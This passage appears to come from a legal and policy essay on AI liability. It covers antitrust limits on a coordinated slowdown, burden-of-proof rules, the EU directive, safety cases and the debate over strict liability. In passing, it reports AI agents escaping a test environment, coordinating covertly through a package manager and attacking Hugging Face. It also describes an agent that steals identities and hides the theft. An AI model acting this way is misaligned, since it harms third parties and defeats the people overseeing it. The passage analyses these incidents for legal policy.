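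### The subscribers' lawsuit

The legality of a joint slowdown is already before a court. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed three steps, the second of which was for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

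The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This pressure is the best reason for companies to act together, but it also gives them a motive to conspire, which is why the plaintiffs quote the statement.

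Their case has weaknesses. Chief executives can praise a proposal in public without promising one another to carry it out, and antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down. In July, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI then paused some training and slowed its wider development, well before Amodei's essay.

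The subscribers must also show how the slowdown harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would likewise have to prove that better models would have reached them sooner, and a developer's files may contain release plans that help them do so.

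In the latest reported ruling, in November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and leaves open whether the companies made an agreement and whether any such agreement was lawful.

Even a doubtful suit can discourage cooperation because the potential damages are large. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 10% less for six months. Their loss is $120 million, which is tripled to $360 million in damages. Each company in a conspiracy is liable for the full amount, so a developer that joined reluctantly could have to pay for all of them.

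### The request for a waiver

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a reply in which Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

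The companies' conduct supports Altman on sharing information. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The fear of antitrust suits has not stopped developers from talking, but it is more likely to stop them from agreeing to limit the pace of development. Amodei himself singles out some forms of pacing as legally difficult.

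The White House's support would not necessarily protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agreed on safety measures that restrain competition. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave the companies no immunity.

Competition officials have been sceptical of the request. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety collaboration is already legal and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Kanter's point holds for many faults within a single product, but the developer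 in the running case cannot protect the hospitals by delaying if no other developer delays.

Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust waiver a ruse. Some smaller technology companies also question whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

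Suspicion of joint safety measures has some historical basis. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The department alleged that by promising to move together, the companies had removed the risk that one of them would get ahead and force the others to follow. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. Amodei wants AI companies to compete on safety, and a badly designed agreement could weaken that competition too. A developer that had found a better safeguard might have less reason to introduce it quickly if its rivals had all promised to wait.

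### A waiver, guidance or a duty to justify

Most of the competition experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One accepted that the lack of an exemption might discourage useful cooperation, but still thought a standard-setting body could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety, and that agencies lack the expertise to make that trade-off. The Chamber, a business lobby group, chose the panel and did not name the people it quoted, so the experts' reasons are more informative than the number who held each view.

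| | Waiver passed by Congress | Agency guidance | Duty on the companies to justify the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop private suits? | Yes, within its terms | No, though it may influence judges | Only if the companies prove their justification |
| Who loses if the evidence on safety is evenly balanced? | The customers, who cannot sue | Nobody, if courts refuse to consider safety | The companies |
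| Main danger | Sheltering a cartel | Officials may withdraw it | Useful cooperation may be too hard to prove |

Agencies can issue guidance quickly, and it suits the sharing of warnings, where the law is already fairly permissive. In September, the Justice Department was considering an update to the 2014 statement, according to *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026). The department also tells companies by letter, on request, whether it intends to challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) notes that the department reopened that service in July 2026 but in August withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. A company that relied on such a letter could still face a suit from its subscribers, and no agency can overrule *Professional Engineers*.

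Congress can limit antitrust liability for safety cooperation, as it partially did for joint research projects in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must weigh these projects' effects on competition instead of condemning them outright, and companies that notify the government in advance owe single rather than triple damages if found liable. But the Act generally doesn't cover promises to limit members' other research, so it would protect developers who build a safeguard together more than those who agree to slow development. A waiver for "safety conversations" would have a similar gap unless Congress said whether companies could act on what they had discussed.

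The Defense Production Act comes closest to combining an antitrust waiver with a burden of proof on the companies. It lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors to meet threats to national defence, and federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the COVID pandemic. Before such an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A company later sued must prove that it qualifies for the Act's legal defence, which it loses if it acted in order to break antitrust law. Applying the Act to AI would require a finding that the agreement addresses a threat to national defence, which might be easier to make for cyberattacks on hospitals than for slower and less certain dangers.

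European law has shown that such a test can count benefits to outsiders. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. The companies had to justify the restriction, and the Commission estimated that its environmental benefits were worth more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. Estimates for AI would be much rougher, because nobody can directly measure the attacks that a delay prevents.

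Under such a rule, the three developers would have to show what the test found, why one company's delay would not be enough and how long the hospitals needed for repairs. They would also have to keep prices and other business plans out of their discussions. A three-month delay tied to a known weakness could plausibly meet that standard. Companies that only exchanged a warning should not have to meet it, because a warning does not keep any product off the market and they already gain little from sending it.

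An open-ended slowdown to let safety research catch up would be much harder to justify, because the companies could not show how much another six months would improve safety. They would also be deciding for themselves how much progress the public should give up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. If Congress ordered every developer to wait, none would need its rivals to promise to wait too.

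## Choosing who must prove what

The European Commission made the washing-machine makers justify their agreement, but under US negligence law, the hospitals suing over the worm must prove that the developer was careless. A legislature could ease that burden slightly or substantially. The options differ mainly in who loses when evidence about the developer's care is missing or evenly balanced.

| Rule | If nobody produces evidence about the developer's care | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
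|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof by the plaintiff | The hospitals lose before a jury hears the case | The hospitals lose |
| Permitted inference of fault | The jury may decide for either side | The hospitals lose |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer loses | The hospitals lose, unless the presumption is of the stronger kind |
| Burden of persuasion on the developer | The developer loses | The developer loses |
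| Proof of safety before release | The developer may not release the model | The developer may not release the model |

Under ordinary proof, the developer can stay silent until the hospitals have enough evidence to reach a jury. The developer is therefore tempted to avoid creating that evidence by testing less and writing less down. US policy currently relies heavily on this rule. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warned that US law might not cover AI agents that go rogue.

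### An inference of fault from a malfunction

The mildest change would let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Courts already do this under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse workers had done wrong, but the court allowed the inference because barrels rarely fall out of windows when people are careful.

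Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop what he calls a malfunction doctrine for AI. A plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way would satisfy the burden of production on breach. The jury could then find the developer negligent without expert testimony, but it would not have to. Many states already allow a similar inference about defective products.

The older form of *res ipsa* requires that the thing that did the damage was under the defendant's exclusive control. This works badly for AI, because control says little about whether a developer was careful. Ramakrishnan prefers a newer form, which requires only that such accidents ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent. To make it more predictable, he suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

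- The model acts much as a human agent would, in a way that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it.
- The model violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by third parties.

Either would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself or endorses a user's delusion that his family is plotting to murder him.

The first definition also fits the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The researcher Soham Mehta said at a panel, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, that the agents had used a software package manager as a message board to coordinate during a training run, and then gained unauthorised access to the internet. A person who did that would probably be committing a computer crime. Hugging Face could therefore reach a jury without expert testimony on how OpenAI should have isolated its training environment. It might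 still recover nothing, because tort law generally doesn't compensate a company for the cost of investigating an intrusion that didn't damage its property or data. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts consider a new duty of care for such losses.

The hospital worm is a harder case. If the attacker openly asked for a program to wreck hospital equipment, a human programmer who wrote it would be helping with a crime, so the model malfunctioned. But if the attacker split the job into innocent-looking pieces, an honest programmer might have written the same code. The doctrine is much better suited to rogue agents and harmful conversations than to disguised misuse.

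One objection is that plaintiffs who can win by showing a malfunction have less reason to investigate a company's internal decisions, so the public loses what they would have found. Ramakrishnan thinks this has some merit, but that it is wrong to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He also notes that the families suing OpenAI have alleged internal misconduct in detail, which is unsurprising when bad conduct raises the damages. That reply is convincing for deaths but less so for a $20,000 claim, where a lawyer would gladly skip the investigation.

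Under a permitted inference, the developer does not have to show anything, but if it offers no evidence, the jury will hear only about the malfunction. The developer therefore has some reason to keep proof of its testing. It may also give its agents less freedom, or stop making specific safety promises because a plaintiff could say it violated the expectations they created. A statute could weaken this reason to avoid promises by listing the expectations itself, for instance that a model must not break into computers its user has no right to enter.

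A similar proposal is before Congress. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let circumstantial evidence support an inference that an AI product was defective if the harm is of a kind that such defects ordinarily cause. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, plaintiffs alleging a defective design would otherwise have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, which takes expertise that few people outside the leading developers have.

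### Proving that the model caused the harm

None of this helps hospitals that can't show which model the attacker used. Judge Calabresi's rule in *Zuchowicz* lets a jury infer that carelessness caused an accident if it made that kind of accident more likely, but the jury must first know whose carelessness was involved. American courts have relaxed that requirement in a few situations.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell whose it was, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. The hospitals could use this rule if they had narrowed the search to two models and both developers had been careless, but not if one of the two had tested its model properly.

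The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed cancer decades later and could not find out which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share, unless a manufacturer proved it could not have made the pills. All the companies sold essentially the same drug, so market share was a fair measure of the risk each had created. It would be a less fair measure for AI developers, because models differ enormously in how much they help attackers, and a popular model with good safeguards might have contributed to fewer attacks than an obscure one without any.

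The most useful precedent for missing logs is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. By the same reasoning, a developer that broke a duty to keep logs would have to prove that the attacker had not used its model.

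This reasoning needs a limit when a developer publishes its model's weights, because the developer cannot log what other people do with the model on their own machines. Without a limit, every developer of such a model would be a suspect in every attack. The hospitals should first have to show that the model was available to the attacker and could have done what the attack required.

Courts can also allow a jury to assume that destroyed evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it. But in federal court, a jury may assume this about lost electronic records only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The duty to preserve records also usually begins when a company expects a lawsuit. This rule will rarely apply to a developer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days or never runs a safety test.

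### Presumptions and the European directive

A rebuttable presumption under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the opposing party to produce contrary evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion, so one credible witness to a pre-release test may be enough to remove the presumption. California's Evidence Code recognises this kind of presumption and a stronger kind, which requires the opposing party to prove that the presumed fact is untrue.

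A presumption also leads a developer to focus on whatever would keep it from applying. If skipping a test on an official list triggers the presumption, the developer will run the listed tests but may drop others, including experiments that look for dangers the legislature had not thought of.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive combines presumptions with rules on access to evidence. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability does not depend on fault. The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage.

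Under Article 9, once claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the manufacturer must, at their request, disclose the relevant evidence it has. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. This is modest by American standards, but many European countries have had nothing like American discovery.

Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

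- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

The court must also presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If a case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

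The word "likely" helps claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges ordinarily have to be fully convinced of a fact, so the provision lowers the standard considerably. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so claimants there may gain very little from it.

A patient injured when the worm shut down a ventilator could claim under the directive, but the hospital chain could not, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The attacker's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model had also contributed to the injury. However, Article 9 covers only evidence that the developer already has. The court may make the developer compile existing data but cannot demand the results of a test the developer never ran, so the patient would have to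 rely on one of the other presumptions. A legislature that copies Article 9 should also require developers to create the records.

Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, 9 December. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the patient would depend on older national law. Judges must interpret that law consistently with the directive as far as they can. The EU's 1985 directive continues to govern models already on the market, unless a model is later changed substantially enough to count as a new product.

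The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal the European Commission made in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have suited the hospitals better. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. In certain cases, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year.

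### When a burden shift makes records worth keeping

The most demanding rule a court can apply after an accident puts the full burden of persuasion on the developer, which must prove that it took care. Ramakrishnan mentions this as a stronger version of his malfunction doctrine. The rule's main attraction is that a developer hurts its own case by staying silent about its conduct.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of safety records turn out to help the developer in court and 20% to hurt it. The table gives the developer's chance of losing.

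| | No record | Helpful record | Harmful record | Average with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals bear the burden | 20% | 10% | 90% | 26% |
| Developer bears the burden | 80% | 20% | 95% | 35% |

If the hospitals bear the burden of proof on their $40 million claim, keeping a record raises the developer's expected damages from $8 million to $10.4 million. If the developer bears the burden, keeping a record lowers them from $32 million to $14 million. Shifting the burden to the developer raises the share of records that can be harmful before recordkeeping increases expected damages from 12.5% to 80%.

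The shift weakens, but does not remove, a developer's incentive to hide a bad result it has already seen. If the staff run the test informally and find something terrible, writing it up raises the chance of losing from 80% to 95% even after the shift. The developer does best to record only good results, which lowers its average chance of losing from 35% to 32%. A rule that made developers commit, before running a test, to recording the result would help, as would a surcharge for missing records. Ramakrishnan suggests something similar, extra damages for a developer that is liable for an incident it did not discover and disclose. In this example, a surcharge of $7.5 million would remove the gain from hiding a bad result after the shift, compared with $140 million if the burden were on the hospitals.

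Punitive damages can also undo much of the benefit of keeping records. If a harmful record triples the award to $120 million, the developer expects to pay $29.2 million with records and $32 million without. Keeping records still saves $2.8 million, but a slightly larger award would make it more expensive than not keeping them.

The shift fails altogether if the same records would help the hospitals identify the model. In the earlier figures, the hospitals can prove which model the attacker used 60% of the time with logs and 10% of the time without them. If the developer keeps logs and a safety record, its overall chance of losing is 60% of 35%, or 21%. If it keeps neither, its chance of losing is 10% of 80%, or 8%. A developer that has to prove its care can still escape liability by making sure nobody connects it to the attack, so a burden shift on care needs to be combined with a rule like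 the one in *Haft*.

Courts must also be able to tell demanding tests from easy ones. If 95% of easy tests produce a record that helps the developer, and juries give those records the same credit as records of demanding tests, the developer's chance of losing falls to about 24%, compared with 35% for an honest testing programme. The developer would then run tests it was almost certain to pass and keep excellent records of them.

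Even where the shift works as intended, it raises costs for careful developers. One that starts keeping records after the shift still sees its expected damages on this claim rise from $8 million to $14 million. In response, it may stop publishing weights, drop customers whose use it cannot document, or avoid new safety methods that are unfamiliar to juries. In Kaplow's terms, these are chilling costs, to be weighed against the benefit of deterring shortcuts. Shifting the burden only when a test is missing or falsified would avoid these costs for developers whose records are in order.

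### Proof of safety before release

All of these rules operate after someone is hurt. A licensing rule would make the developer persuade a regulator beforehand, usually with a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

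The main claim for the model in the running case might be that releasing it will not make successful attacks on hospitals appreciably more common. The developer could support this by showing that the model can give novices little help, or that its safeguards stop novices from getting help. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted such arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from incapability gets harder to make as models improve.

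Proving safety takes far more evidence than proving care. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get help with an attack and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. That may be a respectable amount of testing, but if attackers make a million attempts after the release, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 successes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million failures in a row, and real attackers may still think of methods the testers did not try. Because no developer can prove that there is no risk, the regulator would have to state how much is acceptable.

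Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. An AI developer writing its own case has a stronger motive to argue for release, so the regulator needs reviewers who can challenge its argument.

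This rule gives developers a strong reason to test, but it may block the release of useful models whose safety nobody can yet demonstrate, and small companies may stop building them. It could also lead developers to do more of their risky work inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during training, before any release, so a rule that applies only from release would not have covered that conduct.

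The early draft of California's SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, did not go as far as requiring developers to prove their models safe, though the bill is often remembered that way. Weil (2024) explained in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that a developer could have avoided most duties if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage. An honest and reasonable mistake about this would not have violated the law. Other developers would have needed a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm.

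The developer had to satisfy itself on these points, but in court the attorney general would have had to prove that it had fallen short. Weil thought this would be extraordinarily difficult if nobody had yet devised a better safety plan, and preferred strict liability. Lawmakers later replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that across US states up to June 2026, the most demanding bills likewise failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

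### What the current bills require

Two newer proposals make opposite choices. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, has written a model bill for state legislatures, and Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill in Congress. Neither bill includes a general requirement that developers prove they took care.

| Proposal | What the developer must prove | What the other side must prove |
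|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early draft | Nothing in court | That the developer broke a duty, for example because its safety plan did not give reasonable assurance |
| AI LEAD Act | Nothing on the central question of defect | Defect and causation, with help from circumstantial evidence |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | That someone else substantially altered the model and so caused the harm, if it relies on that defence | Defect and causation, with a possible inference from missing records |
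| Anthropic's draft | Nothing | That the model poses an imminent danger of catastrophe |

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would decide whether a model was defective under existing product law, taking account of its developer's testing, safeguards and monitoring. The developer would have to keep records of these for at least six years after release. If it failed to produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference on any point they were relevant to.

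The duty requires records "sufficient to establish" what testing took place, so unlike Article 9 of the European directive, it appears to cover tests that the developer never wrote up. But the required records also include any decision to release a model despite known risks, the most damaging document a developer could have. In the record-keeping example, with the burden still on the hospitals, a developer would prefer to reveal a bad result only if the inference raised its chance of losing without records from 20% to above 90%. Because the inference is optional, few developers would expect it to do that reliably.

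The bill's only real burden shift concerns models that other people have modified. A developer that blames someone else's changes must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the changes were substantial and that they caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) does not count, nor do changes the developer should have known its release would enable. The Future of Life Institute justifies its approach on the grounds that developers have almost exclusive access to design choices, training data and test results. This supports making developers account for their own testing, but it is a poor reason to make them prove what an anonymous stranger did to published weights, since they may know no more about that than the hospitals do. The better justification is that the developer chose to publish the weights, but a legislature that accepts this reasoning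 should expect fewer developers to publish them.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act focuses on who can sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. On the same day, the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A clear right to sue would help the hospitals, which were never the developer's customers. But that right is of limited use without evidence of what the developer did, so such a bill works best alongside a disclosure duty or one of the presumptions.

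Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government when it seeks to stop a dangerous model before it does harm. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger on roughly the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC to halt the model, which would stay in use if the judge was undecided.

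The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Requiring a judge's approval for such orders would protect developers from arbitrary ones, but it would also protect a developer that deserved to be stopped. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

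The government could rely partly on evidence from independent evaluators, who would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay the evaluators directly, provided the fee did not depend on the findings. A developer could still choose an evaluator known for leniency. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this danger in the policy framework behind the bill and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

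The same framework included an option for an agency to seek to stop further releases if a developer had not published a required report or had not given its evaluator enough time or access. This would make the government's task much easier, because a judge can decide whether a report is missing without predicting a catastrophe. To prevent delay, the framework would also allow temporary halts in urgent cases, but these would lapse if a court did not uphold them.

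If the government has to prove danger, the statute should specify how probable the disaster must be, which is different from how sure the judge must be. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 2% chance that a model will help someone do $100 billion of damage within a month. The expected loss is $2 billion, but a judge who takes "imminent danger" to mean a probable disaster would allow the release. If the law instead set the threshold at a 1% chance, the government would only have to persuade the judge that the risk was more likely than not at least 1%.

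## Choosing whether liability follows from harm or from fault

If a developer has to prove it took care, it can still win the hospitals' case by doing so. Strict liability would remove that defence. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether strict liability would be a better rule for frontier AI.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. He thinks courts should also apply strict liability to creating powerful systems that nobody fully understands.

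His main complaint about negligence is that courts examine a defendant's precautions but not the decision to go ahead. A developer that has done all the standard training and testing is unlikely to be liable if someone gets around its safeguards to run an enormous scam, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, the injured party cannot point to a precaution that the developer should have taken.

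Strict liability can change whether a developer releases a model. In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to earn $30 million from a release. It has taken every known precaution, but the model will still do $50 million of harm to outsiders on average. If courts look only at precautions, the developer pays for none of that harm and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and expects to lose $20 million, so it waits until it can make the model safer.

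Weil doesn't accept best practice as a defence. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to a catastrophe. Weil objected that even the best practices known may not be good enough, and that developers should sometimes hold a model back until practices improve. A developer usually knows more than any regulator about when to wait, and making it pay for the harm gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

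Weil also argues that liability can work while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A developer that believes its model is safe expects to pay little and can release it. But a developer that badly underestimates the danger will underestimate its liability too.

He helped design a narrower rule in Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the theft. The victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, whatever precautions it had taken. The bill would not help the hospitals, because the attacker intended to create the worm.

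### Whether a release can itself be careless

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil describes negligence law too narrowly. One can call the release of a dangerous model too much activity or too little care, and he finds the second description more natural. Courts have long accepted that it can be careless to do something at all. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk. (The club won, because the risk was very small.)

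Judges decline to question some risky choices, such as a driver's decision to take the scenic route. Ramakrishnan attributes this partly to social norms, which tolerate ordinary driving but not the release of an AI system whose dangers nobody can predict. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without separating precautions from the decision to act. He thinks a developer that told those jurors it had no way to make its model less dangerous would risk punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead claimed that they had taken reasonable precautions.

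Those filings are weak evidence, because few of the cases have progressed far and a defendant has little reason to lead with its least attractive argument. Ramakrishnan argues persuasively that a court may find a release itself negligent, but the hospitals would still have to prove that this particular release was unreasonable. To show that the developer should have kept the model off the market, they may need evidence about everything the model is used for, whereas showing that it skipped a test takes evidence about that test. A legislature that prefers negligence could ease this burden by stating that a release can itself be a failure of care, and by making the developer produce its reasons for going ahead.

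### Benefits the developer does not collect

Suppose the model in the invented example is also worth $60 million to people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients who get a correct diagnosis sooner. Releasing it would then bring society $90 million in benefits and $50 million in harm, a net gain of $40 million. Strict liability would still stop the release, because the developer would have to pay for all of the harm but would collect only $30 million of the benefits. A court applying negligence could count the other $60 million and excuse the release, if someone could prove those benefits.

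This is Ramakrishnan's central objection. A traditional answer is that an activity that cannot pay for its own damage ought to stop, as an English judge wrote of a dangerous machine in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan replies that liability has probably driven vaccines and other valuable products off the market. Liability can also change what a developer sells and to whom. A developer might prefer business customers to the public, because some members of the public will use a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The developer might also make its model refuse to answer useful questions, such as those about medicine doses.

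Weil responds that customers who value AI enough will cover the cost of liability through higher prices. This is plausible for a business that pays for each use. It is less plausible for a subscriber, who cannot pay extra for one answer about a medicine, and it fails for people who benefit without being customers.

Ramakrishnan quotes a more general answer from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell argues that when an activity helps outsiders, the government should subsidise it and keep strict liability, so that the developer collects the benefit and still pays for the harm. Weil's proposed subsidies, including grants, tax credits and prizes, follow the same logic. In the invented example, any subsidy above $20 million would make the release worthwhile.

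The same grant would not give the developer a reason to let its model answer questions about medicine. In the earlier illustration, a million answers earned the developer $10,000 and led to $1 million of harm. The developer would keep the grant whether or not the model answered, so refusing would still save it $990,000. A payment of 99 cents per answer would remove the reason to refuse, but officials would have to decide which answers deserved it, or developers would collect the money for useless ones. The government would also bear nearly all the cost of the harm.

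Shavell's combination of strict liability and a precisely targeted subsidy is better in principle, but if Ramakrishnan is right that legislatures are unlikely to create such a subsidy, a drafter who adopts strict liability now will get it without the subsidy.

A legislature could instead limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw the line clearly. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is presumably abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, is harder to classify. These abilities differ in how much harm they are likely to do, which a negligence court would consider anyway. Courts are also reluctant to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, and dangerous abilities are likely to spread to many models. A statute can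 avoid these difficulties by setting a threshold for the harm done, but a developer then won't know in advance which rule will apply to it.

### When the developer cannot pay

Liability deters a developer less when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The company can choose one of three safety programmes or do nothing. His figures are enough to work out what it would do under strict liability, where a disaster would cost it the full $5 billion but no more.

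| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Company's expected loss | Company's total cost | Society's total cost |
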